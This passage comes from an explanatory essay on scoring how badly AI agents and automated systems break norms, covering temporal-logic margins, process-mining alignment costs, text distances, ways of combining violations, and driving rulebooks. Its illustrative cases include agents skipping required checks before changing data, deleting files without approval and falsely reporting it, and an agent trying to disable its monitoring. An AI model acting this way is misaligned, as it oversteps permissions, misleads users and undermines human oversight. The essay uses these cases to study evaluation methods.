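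They tested five rules on 998 synthetic orders, 782 hospital records of patients with sepsis, and 9,658 loan applications. Their best method trains a neural network to predict both whether a case will break the rule and by how much. The table compares the network's average error in predicting the magnitude with the error from always guessing the average magnitude. The last column is the chance that the network gives a violating case a higher risk than a compliant one, so 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

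| Rule | Cases that broke it | Error when guessing the average (days) | Error of the network (days) | Chance of ranking a violation higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship within 24 hours of confirmation | 41% | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Give antibiotics within 1 hour of triage | 63% | 6.06 | 3.64 | 0.56 |
| Measure lactic acid within 3 hours of triage | 25% | 11.05 | 8.67 | 0.87 |
| Start a scheduled loan validation within 2 days | 20% | 1.42 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
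| Finish the validation within 20 minutes | 15% | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

The network had a lower error than guessing the average on every rule. But guessing the average is a weak baseline when most cases comply, since the true magnitude for those cases is 0, and always guessing 0 would be a harder test. The error of guessing the average is at least twice the share of compliant cases times the average. For the lactic acid rule, that error was 11.05. If a quarter of the test data broke the rule, as a quarter of all cases did, the average was at most 11.05/1.5, or about 7.4 days. The error of always guessing 0 equals the average, so it would be lower than the network's 8.67. The results show that a model can be trained on magnitudes without getting worse at pass/fail prediction, but they are weaker evidence that it predicts the magnitudes well.

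The lactic acid rule also shows a problem with the measure. In 94% of the violations, the hospital never did the test, so there was no delay to calculate. Chen and colleagues used the length of the whole case as the magnitude instead, to mark these violations as severe. But this can make a missing test look less severe than a late one. A patient who gets the test after 10 hours has a magnitude of 7 hours, while one who leaves after 5 hours without it has a magnitude of 5. An evaluator who scores an AI agent by how late it acts therefore needs a separate rule for required actions it never takes.

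### Margins from temporal logic

Many norms concern what happens over time, such as "always stay below the limit" or "eventually report back". Temporal logic is a formal language for rules of this kind. In signal temporal logic, a version for numerical measurements, every formula has a margin as well as a true-or-false value. A positive margin means that the behaviour complied with room to spare, and a negative margin means that it broke the rule. The margin of a complex rule comes from the margins of its parts:

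- The rule "speed is below 60" has a margin of 60 − speed.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smallest margin of its parts, and "or" takes the largest.
- "Always" takes the smallest margin at any moment, and "eventually" takes the largest.

*FixDrive* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) uses such margins to repair the behaviour of self-driving cars. In one example, the rule is that the speed must always be below 60 km/h. A car starts from rest and gains 1 km/h at each time step until it reaches 90. The margin starts at 60, falls by 1 per step, and ends at −30. Because the rule must hold at every step, the margin of the whole drive is the smallest of these values, −30, and the violation score is 30.

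Sun and colleagues identify two moments in such a record. The moment of violation is the first step when the margin is 0 or less, here step 60. The near miss is the first step when the margin falls to a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 5, this is step 55, when the car is doing 55 km/h and still complies. The violation score is 0 both then and when the car stood still, so an evaluator who wants to record near misses has to keep the positive margins too.

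The threshold is a choice. Sun and colleagues gave images of both moments to a language model, which then proposed changes to the car's driving strategy. They tried seven thresholds in eight scenarios. A threshold of 1 led to an effective repair in four scenarios, 10 in seven, 15 in all eight, and 20 and above in six. In the speed example, a threshold of 15 would move the near miss back to step 45. The experiment tested which pair of images helped the language model, not how close to the limit a car can safely get.

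Researchers who study software agents use "near miss" differently, to describe an agent that skips a required check but still gets the right result (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, *Near-Miss*, 2026). For example, a customer says that she booked a flight this morning, and the agent cancels it under a 24-hour rule without looking up the date. If she told the truth, the database ends up as it should. In *Near-Miss*, 8–17% of the airline test runs that changed data contained such a case, depending on the model. *PolicyGuide* (2026) counts individual changes instead of whole runs. In successful runs with a standard agent, 25.4% of the changes in airline tasks and 47.6% in retail tasks lacked a required lookup.

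The car at 55 km/h has broken no rule. The agent that skipped the lookup met the rule about results but broke the one about procedure, so its violation score should be above 0 if the compliant set contains action sequences.

Margins are also ambiguous at the boundary of a strict rule. At exactly 60 km/h, a car breaks the rule "below 60", but its violation score is max(0, 0) = 0, which is supposed to mean compliance. This happens because compliant speeds can be arbitrarily close to 60, so none is the nearest. Sun and colleagues count a margin of 0 as a violation, whereas *Guided by Stars* (2025) counts it as compliance. Writing the rule as "at most 60" avoids the conflict.

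A more serious weakness is that "always" keeps only the worst moment, so a car that touches 90 for a second gets the same −30 as one that holds 90 for an hour. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) compares several other definitions, and *Quantitative monitoring of STL with edit distance* (Jakšić, Bartocci and colleagues, 2018) proposes one that reflects errors in timing as well as size.

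The choice of measured quantity can also limit how low the margin can go. In the *FixDrive* experiments, the rule against collisions requires the car to stay more than 0.1 metres from other objects. The margin was −0.1 in both scenarios where the original software crashed. This is the lowest possible value, because a distance cannot fall below 0, so a scraped bumper and a fatal crash would score the same. The evaluator would have to measure something else, such as the speed at impact, to tell them apart.

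### What a margin says about distance

*Diagnosis and Repair for Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2016) describes the size of the margin as an estimate of the distance to the behaviours that satisfy the rule. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) shows more exactly that if no measurement changes by more than some amount, the margin changes by at most a constant times that amount. For "always below 60" the constant is 1, so if the margin is −30, at least one speed has to change by 30 or more to satisfy the rule.

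The constant depends on the rule's wording. "Twice the speed is below 120" forbids the same speeds as "the speed is below 60", but the margin at 90 is 120 − 180 = −60 instead of 60 − 90 = −30. The constant is now 2, so the smallest possible change in speed is still 60 / 2 = 30. If evaluators compare margins across rules without checking the constants, the differences they find may come from the wording.

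The margin gives only a lower bound on the distance to compliance, which may be much larger. Suppose a car must drive below 40 km/h and above 60 km/h. At 50 km/h, each half of the rule has a margin of −10, so the whole rule does too. But no speed satisfies both halves, so the distance to compliance is infinite.

Margins suit quantities such as speed, and the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) calls them natural for physical and robotic agents. Norms for software agents more often concern yes-or-no facts, such as whether the user gave approval. Elkoussy and Perez therefore use temporal formulas that are only true or false, and their degrees come entirely from the weights. *Confidence over Time* (2026), however, gets margins from a language model by applying the logic to the model's confidence at each step of its reasoning. These margins show whether the confidence follows a specified pattern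 and don't measure the severity of anything the model did.

### The cost of editing a sequence of actions

For actions without numerical limits, the evaluator can measure how much the log would have to change to comply. Process mining, a field that analyses business processes from their logs, has a standard method for this, called alignment. An alignment inserts and removes steps until the log fits the prescribed process. Each inserted or removed step adds 1 by default, as *Conformance Checking of Mixed-paradigm Process Models* (2020) explains, and the distance is the lowest total among the possible alignments. *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (Schwanen and van der Aalst, 2026) points out that these changes can have different weights, because removing one step may be harmless while removing another ruins the process.

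Suppose an agent must get approval before it deletes a file. It opens a file, deletes it and reports what it did. The evaluator assigns a weight of 3 to inserting an approval and 5 to removing a deletion.

| Repair | Resulting sequence | Complies? | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert the approval just before the deletion | open, approval, delete, report | Yes | 3 |
| Insert the approval at the start | approval, open, delete, report | Yes | 3 |
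| Insert the approval after the deletion | open, delete, approval, report | No | – |
| Remove the deletion | open, report | Yes | 5 |
| Insert the approval and remove the deletion | open, approval, report | Yes | 8 |

The violation score is 3. Two compliant sequences tie for nearest, which does not affect the score. No compliant sequence is closer, because each one either has an approval before the deletion or has no deletion.

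The score here is the lower of two weights, one for inserting the approval and one for leaving the file alone. If inserting the approval has a weight of 4, the score rises to 4 and the nearest sequences stay the same. If its weight is 6, the nearest sequence becomes "open, report" and the score is 5. Raising the weight further has no effect. If every change has the default weight of 1, the score is 1 and the two options tie.

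It makes sense to give an inserted approval a high weight, because the agent can ask for approval but only the user can give it. Inserting one into the log assumes that the user would have agreed. If the user would have refused, only the sequences without the deletion are realistic, and the score is 5. Identical logs can therefore have different scores, depending on whether the user would have agreed.

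The scope of an approval matters even more. If every file needs its own approval, an agent that deletes 100 files without asking is at distance 300. If one approval can cover all of them, it is at distance 3, the same as the agent that deleted a single file. (Whether the cost of a repair tracks the harm at all is a separate question.)

The score also depends on which kinds of edit the evaluator allows. Suppose another agent asks for approval just after deleting the file, and the user grants it. If the evaluator allows only insertions and removals, the smallest repair is to insert an approval before the deletion, which adds 3 to the score, so asking late is as bad as not asking. If the evaluator also allows moving a step and counts each move as 1, the score is 1.

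A small repair can leave an inconsistent log. If the evaluator removes the deletion, the log still contains the agent's report that it deleted the file. The norm on approval does not cover reports, so "open, report" complies with it. An evaluator who wants the repaired log to be truthful has to exclude false reports from the compliant set, and the distance is then 5 plus the weight of correcting the report.

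Some researchers measure the distance to a single correct sequence instead of the whole compliant set. Elkoussy and Perez do this for part of a training reward, counting the right tool with the wrong inputs as 0.5 and any other edit as 1. *Rewarding Structural Conformance of Reasoning using Process Mining* (2025) similarly compares a model's reasoning with one reference. This is practical when a task has only one correct procedure. But if the reference is "open, approval, delete, report", an agent can open the file, decide not to delete it and report that decision without breaking any norm, and still be two insertions away from the reference.

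Dividing the cost by the length of the log causes a different problem, because a violation then barely lowers the score of an agent that also does a lot of harmless work. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) describes a common score, which divides the cost of the best alignment by the worst-case cost and subtracts the result from 1. Suppose each edit has a cost of 1 and the worst case is removing every step. The three-step log then scores 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. If the same unapproved deletion happens in a run of 300 steps, the score is about 0.997.

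### Distance between texts

Essays and advice have no steps to insert or remove, so one option is to compare them using an embedding model. The model turns each text into a vector (a list of numbers), and texts with similar content tend to get vectors that point in similar directions. The evaluator collects examples of compliant answers and finds the one whose vector is closest to the output's. The usual distance is 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two vectors. It is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles.

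This method needs no rubric or list of permitted actions, and it takes little compute. Its typical failure comes from measuring similarity of content when a norm may depend on a single word. "Take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" share a subject and almost all their wording, so their vectors can be very close, while a safe answer in an unusual style may be much further from every example. A compliant answer that nobody thought to include also gets a positive score, so a positive score does not always mean a violation, and the evaluator needs a cut-off to decide which scores do.

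The measure also violates the triangle inequality, so it is not a distance in the strict sense. If three vectors point at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the value between neighbours is 1 − cos 45°, or about 0.29. The two steps from the first to the last add up to about 0.59, which is less than the direct value of 1. Using the angle itself fixes this without changing which example is closest, but it doesn't help with the dose.

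### Repairs give only an upper bound

A person or a language model can also edit the text until it complies and count the changes. The count for any compliant rewrite is an upper bound on the distance, because a smaller edit might also make the text comply.

Schwanen and van der Aalst give an example in which a process consists of one or more blocks, each either *a*, *a*, *b* or *a*, *b*, *a*, followed by a final *b*. The recorded log is *a*, *b*, *a*, *a*. One repair inserts three steps to produce *a*, *b*, *a*, *a*, *a*, *b*, *b*. Another removes the last *a* and inserts a *b* in its place, which takes two edits, the fewest possible. An evaluator who stopped after the first repair would have reported a distance of 3 instead of 2.

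Finding the smallest repair can take a computer too long. Schwanen and van der Aalst prove that the problem is NP-complete for some very simple kinds of process model, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. For a broader class of models, it is PSPACE-complete, and PSPACE contains all of NP. The problem becomes tractable when the process is at only one point at a time, with no parallel branches. An evaluator may therefore be able to compute exact scores for one agent that follows a checklist, but not for a team of agents working in parallel. Faster approximate methods never underestimate the size of the smallest repair, so when two methods disagree about the same log, the lower estimate is closer to the truth, as *I Will Survive* (2022) notes.

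Upper bounds are risky for comparing systems. Suppose the smallest repairs found have size 4 for system X's output and 6 for system Y's. The true distances could be 4 and 2, in which case Y is closer to compliance. The comparison is safe only with proof that no repair of Y's output is smaller than 4. For numerical rules, a temporal-logic margin can supply such a lower bound. For free text, the best available lower bound is usually one edit, since any non-compliant output needs at least that.

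The score also depends on the editor's effort, because an editor who spends an hour on an output will tend to find a smaller repair than one who spends a minute. If a developer's staff search harder for repairs to their own model's outputs than to a competitor's, their model will look better. Giving every output the same editors and the same time removes this advantage, though the scores remain upper bounds on the distance from compliance.

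### Costs that depend on direction

A strict distance is the same in both directions, but the weights given to repairs often are not. Inserting a missing approval might count as 3, while removing one that is already in the log counts as 1. The voting framework still applies with such weights. Hadjibeyli and Wilson require only that a distance be 0 from anything to itself and that a detour never be shorter than the direct route. They allow asymmetric and infinite distances. A candidate's score uses only the distance from the actual election to the consensus elections, not the distance back.

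Two of their examples work in only one direction. One counts the voters that must be removed to turn one election into another, and the other counts the voters that must be added. If removing two voters turns one election into another, removing more voters can't reverse the change. With the Condorcet class, counting removals gives Young's rule, and counting additions gives the maximin rule, which favours the candidate whose worst head-to-head result is best.

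Removing voters from the five-voter election can never make *c* the Condorcet winner, but adding six voters who rank *c* first would be enough. So *c* is infinitely far from consensus if voters can only be removed, but six steps away if they can be added.

An evaluator of AI agents faces a similar choice between measuring edits to the log and measuring the actions needed to repair the damage. An edit can add an approval that never happened, while a repair has to start from the present state of the world. If the agent deleted a file that has no backup, the log is still at distance 3, but the repair distance is infinite. An infinite score correctly shows that nobody can undo the damage, but it is the same whether the agent destroyed one holiday photo or a hospital's records.

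Direction also matters when an evaluator reports near misses and violations on one scale. *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules* (2020) defines a signed distance that is positive inside the set of permitted behaviours and negative outside it, and does not assume symmetry. With the weights above, the compliant sequence "open, approval, delete, report" is 1 away from a violation, because removing the approval has a weight of 1. The sequence without the approval is 3 away from compliance. The two sequences differ only in that step, so margins of +1 and −3 do not mean that the violation is three times as far from the boundary as the near miss.

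## Combining several violations, and how the choice changes the ranking

When an output breaks several norms, the evaluator has to choose a function to combine the separate distances. Suppose three agents do the same task under four norms. They may read only the files the user named, must stay within a budget, must not send needless messages, and must not delete anything without approval. The evaluator measures each agent's distance from compliance with each norm on a common scale from 0 to 10.

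| Output | Files | Budget | Messages | Deletion | Norms broken | Sum | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 4 |

All three outputs fail a pass/fail test. From least to most violating, the order is B, C, A by the number of broken norms; C, B, A by the sum of the violations; and A, C, B by the largest single violation. Each output comes first under one method, and the count and the largest violation give opposite orders.

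### Whether small breaches can outweigh a grave one

If an evaluator counts broken norms, two trivial breaches rank as worse than one catastrophic breach. Summing the sizes of the breaches takes severity into account, but enough small breaches still outweigh a grave one. For example, eight breaches of size 1 would score worse than B's deletion.

If an agent's score is its largest violation, no number of breaches of size 3 outweighs a single breach of size 4. This protects against grave violations but ignores every violation except the largest. After agent B's deletion, it could also break the other three norms by up to 7 each without raising its score. Comparing the second-largest violations when the largest are equal, and so on down the list, fixes this.

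The evaluator can also choose a method in between by raising each distance to a power *p* and adding up the results. If *p* is close to 0, every positive distance becomes roughly 1, so the ranking matches the count. If *p* is 1, the result is the sum of the distances. If *p* is very large, the result depends almost entirely on the largest violation.

| Power *p* | Order, least violating first |
|---|---|
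| Below 0.81 | B, C, A |
| 0.81 to 1.30 | C, B, A |
| 1.30 to 3.53 | C, A, B |
| Above 3.53 | A, C, B |

Adding squares (*p* = 2), for example, gives 27 for A, 49 for B and 20 for C. An evaluator who is sure only that *p* should be between 1 and 3 can therefore say that C violates the norms least, but can't rank A against B.

### Weights and units

The evaluator may think deletion matters more or less than the other norms. If deletion has weight *w* and the other norms keep a weight of 1, B's sum is 7*w*, while C stays at 6 and A at 9. B and C tie when *w* is 6/7 (about 0.86), and B and A tie when *w* is 9/7 (about 1.29). A weight of 0.85 therefore makes B the least violating output and a weight of 1.3 makes it the most violating, but few evaluators could defend a weight that precisely.

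Changing the other weights as well can produce all six orders. For example, weights of 20, 2, 2 and 11 give A 72, B 77 and C 84, an order that none of the methods above produced.

Changing a column's units can have the same effect as weighting it. If the last column measured km/h over a speed limit, converting it to miles per hour would multiply its values by about 0.62. B's sum would fall from 7 to about 4.3, and B would move from second place to first.

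### Strict priority

An evaluator may refuse to trade deletion off against the other norms. Strict priority compares outputs on the most important norm first and uses the next one only to break a tie. If deletion comes first, B is the worst output, and A and C tie. A then ranks above C if the next norm is the one on files, and below C if it is the one on budget or messages.

The four norms have 24 possible priority orders. B comes first in 16 of them and last in only 6, because it complies fully with three of the four. Strict priority removes the need for weights, but the evaluator still has to justify the order.

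Comparing outputs on the top norm first also gives tiny differences too much influence. If one output is 0.1 from compliance on that norm and another complies fully, the second wins however badly it violates the other norms. Ignoring small differences to avoid this can make the comparisons circular. Suppose the evaluator treats differences of up to 1 on the top norm as ties and breaks them using a second norm. Take three outputs with distances (0, 2), (1, 1) and (2, 0). The second output beats the first and the third beats the second, because each pair ties on the top norm and the winner is closer to compliance on the second norm. But the first beats the third, because they differ by 2 on the top norm.

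### Rulebooks for automated driving

In research on automated driving, the standard format for setting priorities among norms is the rulebook, which Censi and colleagues introduced in 2019. Each rule is a function that measures how much a drive violates it, with 0 for full compliance, and the designer decides which rules outrank which. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) gives the test for comparing two drives. Drive *x* is at least as good as drive *y* if, for every rule that *x* violates more than *y* does, *x* violates some higher-priority rule less than *y* does.

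The designer doesn't have to rank every pair of rules. Suppose the rule on deletion outranks the other three, and those three have no order among themselves. Then A and C are both better than B, but neither is better than the other, because they do equally well on the deletion rule, while A breaks the rules on budget and messages more and C breaks the rule on files more.

If no rule outranks another, then under the test above *x* is at least as good as *y* only if *x* breaks no rule more than *y* does, so A, B and C would all be incomparable. This is not a weighted sum, although *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) describes weighted sums as the case in which all rules have equal rank. An evaluator who wants a weighted sum must first merge the rules into one.

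Rulebooks let each rule have its own measure of severity. Some earlier planning methods measured every violation by how long it lasted, whereas a rulebook can measure a collision by the energy of the impact. In Wongpiromsarn's main example, a car travels at 15 m/s towards pedestrians on a pavement 25 metres ahead. The top rule is to avoid hitting them, with violations measured by the square of the speed at impact. The next rule is to stay in the lane. Below that are keeping traffic moving and passenger comfort, which are not ranked against each other.

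| Manoeuvre | Chance that a pedestrian steps out | Squared impact speed if one does | Average over all cases | Other violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed and lane | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 | None |
| Slow down gently | 1% | 175 | 1.75 | Slows traffic slightly |
| Brake hard to a stop | 2% | 0 | 0 | Stops traffic, uncomfortable |
| Keep speed, move 1 m out of the lane | 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 1 m out of the lane |

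On average, slowing down gently is worse than keeping the same speed, because pedestrians may think the car is letting them cross. In the worst case it is better, because the car hits them at a lower speed. The evaluator therefore has to choose how to summarise the risk before applying the priorities.

Wongpiromsarn also gives each rule a tolerance and treats any risk below it as 0. This avoids circular comparisons, because every manoeuvre has a fixed score on every rule. The tolerances can decide the result, though:

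- With no tolerance for any violation, braking hard is best, because the lane rule outranks traffic flow and comfort.
- If 1 metre outside the lane is acceptable, moving over is best.
- If a 0.1% chance of a collision is acceptable, keeping speed and lane is best.
- If the worst-case squared impact speed may be 175 but not 225, slowing down gently is best, as long as leaving the lane still counts as a violation.

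Each of the four manoeuvres is best under some choice of tolerances, even though the priority order never changes. The priorities are also open to dispute. *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark, sorts rules into groups such as safety-critical rules and passenger comfort. It presents its group orders only as reference baselines, because different driving contexts need different priorities.

### A compliance score for 25 rules

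In July 2026, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, tested a driving planner in simulation on 150 recorded traffic scenes. They scored it on 25 rules at nine priority levels. The score for one rule is:

compliance = 100 × (1 − (time steps at which the rule applies and the car breaks it) / (all time steps))

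The overall score is a weighted mean of the 25 results. Hajieghrary and colleagues warn that a rule that rarely applies gets a high score almost automatically. Suppose a drive has 300 time steps. A stop-sign rule applies at 6 of them, and the car breaks it every time but still scores 98. The speed limit applies at all 300 steps, and the car breaks it at 30, so it gets a lower score of 90 for a rule it obeyed 90% of the time.

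Dividing by the number of steps at which the rule applies would give 0 and 90 instead. Hajieghrary and colleagues keep their formula because they only compare two drivers in the same scenes, where each rule applies about equally often. The formula also ignores severity within a step, so 1 km/h over the limit counts the same as 50 km/h over.

Averages can also hide differences between rules. On sixteen safety and traffic rules, the planner's average was only 0.04 percentage points below that of the recorded human drivers. On the speed limit alone, it was 2.3 points lower. On two other rules, which measured how closely the car followed the human's recorded path, the planner averaged 10.1 points lower. The human recording always scores 100 on those two rules, however well the human drove, so an overall score that includes them rewards imitation as well as good driving.

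### When weights can stand in for priority

The planner groups its constraints into four tiers, from safety down to efficiency, and adds up squared violations with much larger weights for the higher tiers. This isn't strict priority, because a large enough gain in a lower tier can still outweigh a violation in a higher one, so Hajieghrary and colleagues call it a priority bias. They also acknowledge that the top tier mixes square metres with metres. They suggest dividing each quantity by its permitted limit to remove the units, but the chosen limits would then act as weights.

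A month later, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC*, worked out when a weighted sum gives the same plan as strict priority. To illustrate the main idea, suppose every km/h above the speed limit saves time worth 5 points. If the penalty is *w* points per km/h, the best plan obeys the limit whenever *w* is above 5. If the penalty is *w* times the square of the excess, the best excess is 5/(2*w*) km/h, which is 0.025 km/h when *w* is 100 and stays above 0 for any finite weight.

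The weights that work therefore depend on what the car could gain by breaking a rule at that moment. Engineers often use weights such as 100, 10 and 1 for successive tiers. *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* found that nearly equal weights worked in nine of eleven kinds of driving scene. Where the situation did constrain the weights, the comfort tier needed at least about 89, while the usual scheme gave it 10. Weights that worked at one planning step typically failed at the next. The exact theory covers only convex problems, and driving is only approximately convex.

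If all distances are whole numbers from 0 to 10, an evaluator can reproduce strict priority exactly with a weighted sum. With four norms, weights of 1,331, 121, 11 and 1 work, because a one-point difference on the top norm is worth 1,331 points and the lower three norms can add at most 1,330. But if the evaluator grades to one decimal place, a difference of 0.1 on the top norm is worth only about 133 points, and the lower norms can outweigh it.

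### Equivalent lists of criteria can reverse the count

All these methods start from a list of norms, but there is often more than one way to list the same requirement. The philosopher David Miller raised this problem for scientific theories in 1974, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his argument using weather forecasts. Describing the same weather in different basic terms can reverse which of two forecasts has more errors, so counting errors is not a reliable measure of how close a forecast is to the truth.

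The argument carries over to norms. Suppose a customer asks a company to erase her record, which exists in a main database, a backup and an analytics copy. Here are two lists of criteria:

| List 1 | List 2 |
|---|---|
| The main database no longer has the record | The main database no longer has the record |
| The backup no longer has the record | The backup matches the main database on this record |
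| The analytics copy no longer has the record | The analytics copy matches the main database on this record |

An output satisfies all of list 1 if and only if it satisfies all of list 2. Agent X erases the record from the backup and the analytics copy but not from the main database, while Agent Y erases nothing.

| Agent | Failures on list 1 | Failures on list 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 3 |
| Y | 3 | 1 |

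X fails every item on list 2 because the record is still in the main database and neither copy matches it. Y fails only the first item, since all three places still agree.

The relation between the lists is symmetric, although list 2 may look artificial because two of its items compare two places. The backup no longer has the record if and only if "the main database no longer has it" and "the backup matches the main database" are both true or both false. Someone who started from list 2 would therefore see list 1 as the one with compound items. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out about the weather example, logic alone gives no reason to prefer either set of terms.

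The problem also affects sums and largest violations. Suppose two agents are each told to pay exactly €100 to each of two suppliers. The first agent pays €103 and €103, and the second pays €102 and €98. Measured supplier by supplier, the errors are 3 and 3 for the first agent and 2 and 2 for the second, so the second agent is better on both the sum and the largest error. But the same instruction can be stated as paying the first supplier €100 and paying both suppliers the same amount. The errors are then 3 and 0 for the first agent and 2 and 4 for the second, so the first agent is better on both measures.

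Miller extended his argument to numerical predictions in 1975. *Resolution of the Miller-Popper paradox* proposes to answer that version by accounting for the errors and uncertainties in every measurement. This seems unlikely to help with the payments, since the evaluator knows the amounts exactly.

### What independence from wording would cost

Cariani, Pauly and Snyder (2008), in *Decision framing in judgment aggregation*, study the same problem in group decisions. Their example simplifies a 1991 debate about moving Germany's parliament and government from Bonn to Berlin. One of three committee members wants to move both, another only the parliament, and the third only the government. If they vote on each institution separately, both move by two votes to one. If the members keep the same views but vote on whether to move the parliament and whether to keep the two institutions together,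 the parliament moves and the government stays.

A method that gave the same result under every equivalent wording would avoid this problem. Cariani and colleagues prove that only the discrete distance and its multiples have this property.

In the erasure example, the record can be present or absent in three places, so there are eight possible outcomes, and only one complies. For any two of the other seven, some equivalent list of three yes-or-no criteria swaps their scores. A score that is completely independent of wording must therefore give all seven the same value, so it can only distinguish pass from fail.

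But complete independence may be too much to ask, because it covers every logically possible rewording, including many that nobody would put in a policy. Cariani and colleagues treat it as one desirable property among several. It matters most when a group has no agreed wording and nobody has the authority to set one, because people can then manipulate the result by choosing the wording.

### When an authority has issued the wording

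One reply to Miller is that some descriptions are privileged because they pick out properties that really exist in nature. An evaluator can make the more modest claim that, if a regulator has issued list 1, there is a reason to count failures on it and not on a list that someone invented later. The regulator's list also existed before the test, so nobody chose it to favour a particular model.

This reply works best for short, explicit checklists. Legal norms are harder because a norm is not the same as its text, as Sasdelli, Steffes and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Normal Form for Representing Legal Norms and its Visualisation*. German traffic regulations forbid drivers to cross or straddle a solid line, but courts let them cross it to pass a stationary obstacle, an exception that isn't in the text. An evaluator who relied on the text would record violations that the courts don't recognise.

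Even an authoritative text may leave unclear how many norms it contains. A car that crosses a solid line also straddles it on the way over, so the evaluator could count one violation or two. Sasdelli and colleagues also restate obligations as prohibitions, so that a duty to drive at no more than 30 km/h becomes a ban on driving faster than 30 km/h. If a checklist includes both versions, a single breach counts twice.

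The authority may also have an interest in the result. A developer that writes the policy for its own model can merge five rules into one and reduce the number of violations counted without changing the model's behaviour. A legislature usually divides a law into sections to make it readable, not to give every section equal weight in a score.

Another reply to Miller is that the two lists differ in meaning, which is plausible for norms. Both lists describe the same full compliance, but they suit different purposes. X has done better if the norm is meant to protect privacy, because fewer copies remain, and Y has done better if it is meant to keep the databases consistent. An evaluator who knows the purpose can therefore defend one list even if no authority has issued it. If the norm serves both purposes, both lists belong in the analysis.

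### Reporting the comparisons that hold

An evaluator who can't justify a single method can still report the comparisons that don't depend on the choice:

1. Before seeing any results, write down the wordings, ranges of weights and combining functions that are defensible, with a reason for each.
2. Compute the ranking under every combination of these choices.
3. Report one output as less violating than another only if every ranking puts it ahead.
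4. Call all other pairs undetermined, and publish the separate distances so that readers can try other choices.

Suppose the evaluator of A, B and C rejects the count because it ignores severity. The sum, the sum of squares and the largest violation all seem defensible. The evaluator thinks the norm against deletion should have between one and two times the weight of the other norms, and multiplies B's distance by that weight. B's score rises with the weight while the other scores stay the same, so checking the two ends of the range is enough to show whether B's rank changes.

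| Pair | Weight from 1 to 2 | Weight from 1.5 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | C is less violating | C is less violating |
| A and B | Undetermined | A is less violating |
| A and C | Undetermined | Undetermined |

With the narrower range, B is the worst output under every method, and A and C remain unranked. The rulebook that put deletion above the other three norms gave the same partial ranking.

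The list of defensible methods needs as much scrutiny as the results, because adding a method can only remove conclusions. If the evaluator had kept the count as well as the largest violation, all three pairs would be undetermined. A developer whose model looks bad therefore has a reason to propose more methods, and one whose model looks good has a reason to propose fewer, so the evaluator should fix the list before the test.

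Letting the majority of methods decide each pair is less strict, but it can produce a circular ranking, as Condorcet described for elections. The count gives the order B, C, A, the sum of squares gives C, A, B, and the weights of 20, 2, 2 and 11 give A, B, C. Two of these three methods put B ahead of C, two put C ahead of A, and two put A ahead of B. Requiring every method to agree avoids such circles.

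To compare whole systems, an evaluator has to combine distances across outputs as well as norms, and the order of these steps can change the ranking. Suppose system P produces two outputs with distances (4, 0) and (0, 4) on two norms, and system Q produces two outputs, each with distances (3, 0). Taking the largest violation in each output and then averaging gives 4 for P and 3 for Q. Averaging each norm first and then taking the largest gives 2 for P and 3 for Q, which reverses the ranking. The order makes no difference if the evaluator sums the distances across norms instead of taking the largest. An evaluator who uses the largest violation should either justify one order or include both among the methods to compare.

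## Checking that a larger distance means a worse violation

If the violation score counts the words that must be changed to fix a response, a less serious violation can get a higher score. Suppose a chatbot should tell a patient, "Never take more than four tablets in a day", but leaves out "Never". The score is 1, though the patient could end up in hospital. Another chatbot correctly explains how to reset a password but spends 300 words mocking the customer for asking. If an editor has to change 150 of those words, the score is 150 for a response that annoys the customer.

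Giving medical norms a higher weight helps only if the weight is above 150, and a longer insult would need a higher weight still.

### Three meanings of "worse"

One output can be worse than another in at least three ways. Repair distance is how much an output would have to change to comply. Harm is the damage the output does or would probably do. Culpability is how much blame the system, or the people responsible for it, deserve. All three can come apart:

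| Case | Repair distance | Harm | Culpability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dosage instruction without "never" | One word | Possibly severe | Low, if it was a slip |
| Mocking reply about a password | 150 words | Slight | Moderate |
| Agent tries to disable its monitoring, but the command fails | One step | None | High |

A company that wants to know how much editing a model's drafts will need needs the repair distance. Someone deciding whether the chatbot may advise patients needs an estimate of harm. Culpability matters most to a developer looking for models that work against their users, because an agent whose sabotage failed this time may succeed next time. Philosophers disagree about whether a language model can deserve blame, but an evaluator can still record relevant facts, such as whether the agent had read the rule and whether it hid what it did.

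Harm also depends on things outside the output. A patient who knows the drug and ignores the dosage instruction isn't hurt by it. Repair distance is the same whether or not the patient follows the instruction, so it is easier to measure than harm and tempting to use as a substitute.

Published scales can mix harm with culpability. On OpenAI's 0–4 scale for coding agents, for instance, grade 3 is mostly about harm and grade 4 is mostly about culpability.

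### Closer to the ideal, but not better

Economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster described a similar problem in 1956 in their theory of the second best. They argued that if something blocks one condition for the best outcome, satisfying the others may no longer be the best course. No real economy satisfies all the conditions of a perfectly competitive market, and according to their theory, satisfying as many as possible can lead to a worse outcome. Gradoz (2025) recounts in *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best* that the original article contained errors in its proofs, and that both economists later reprinted a corrected version from 1973.

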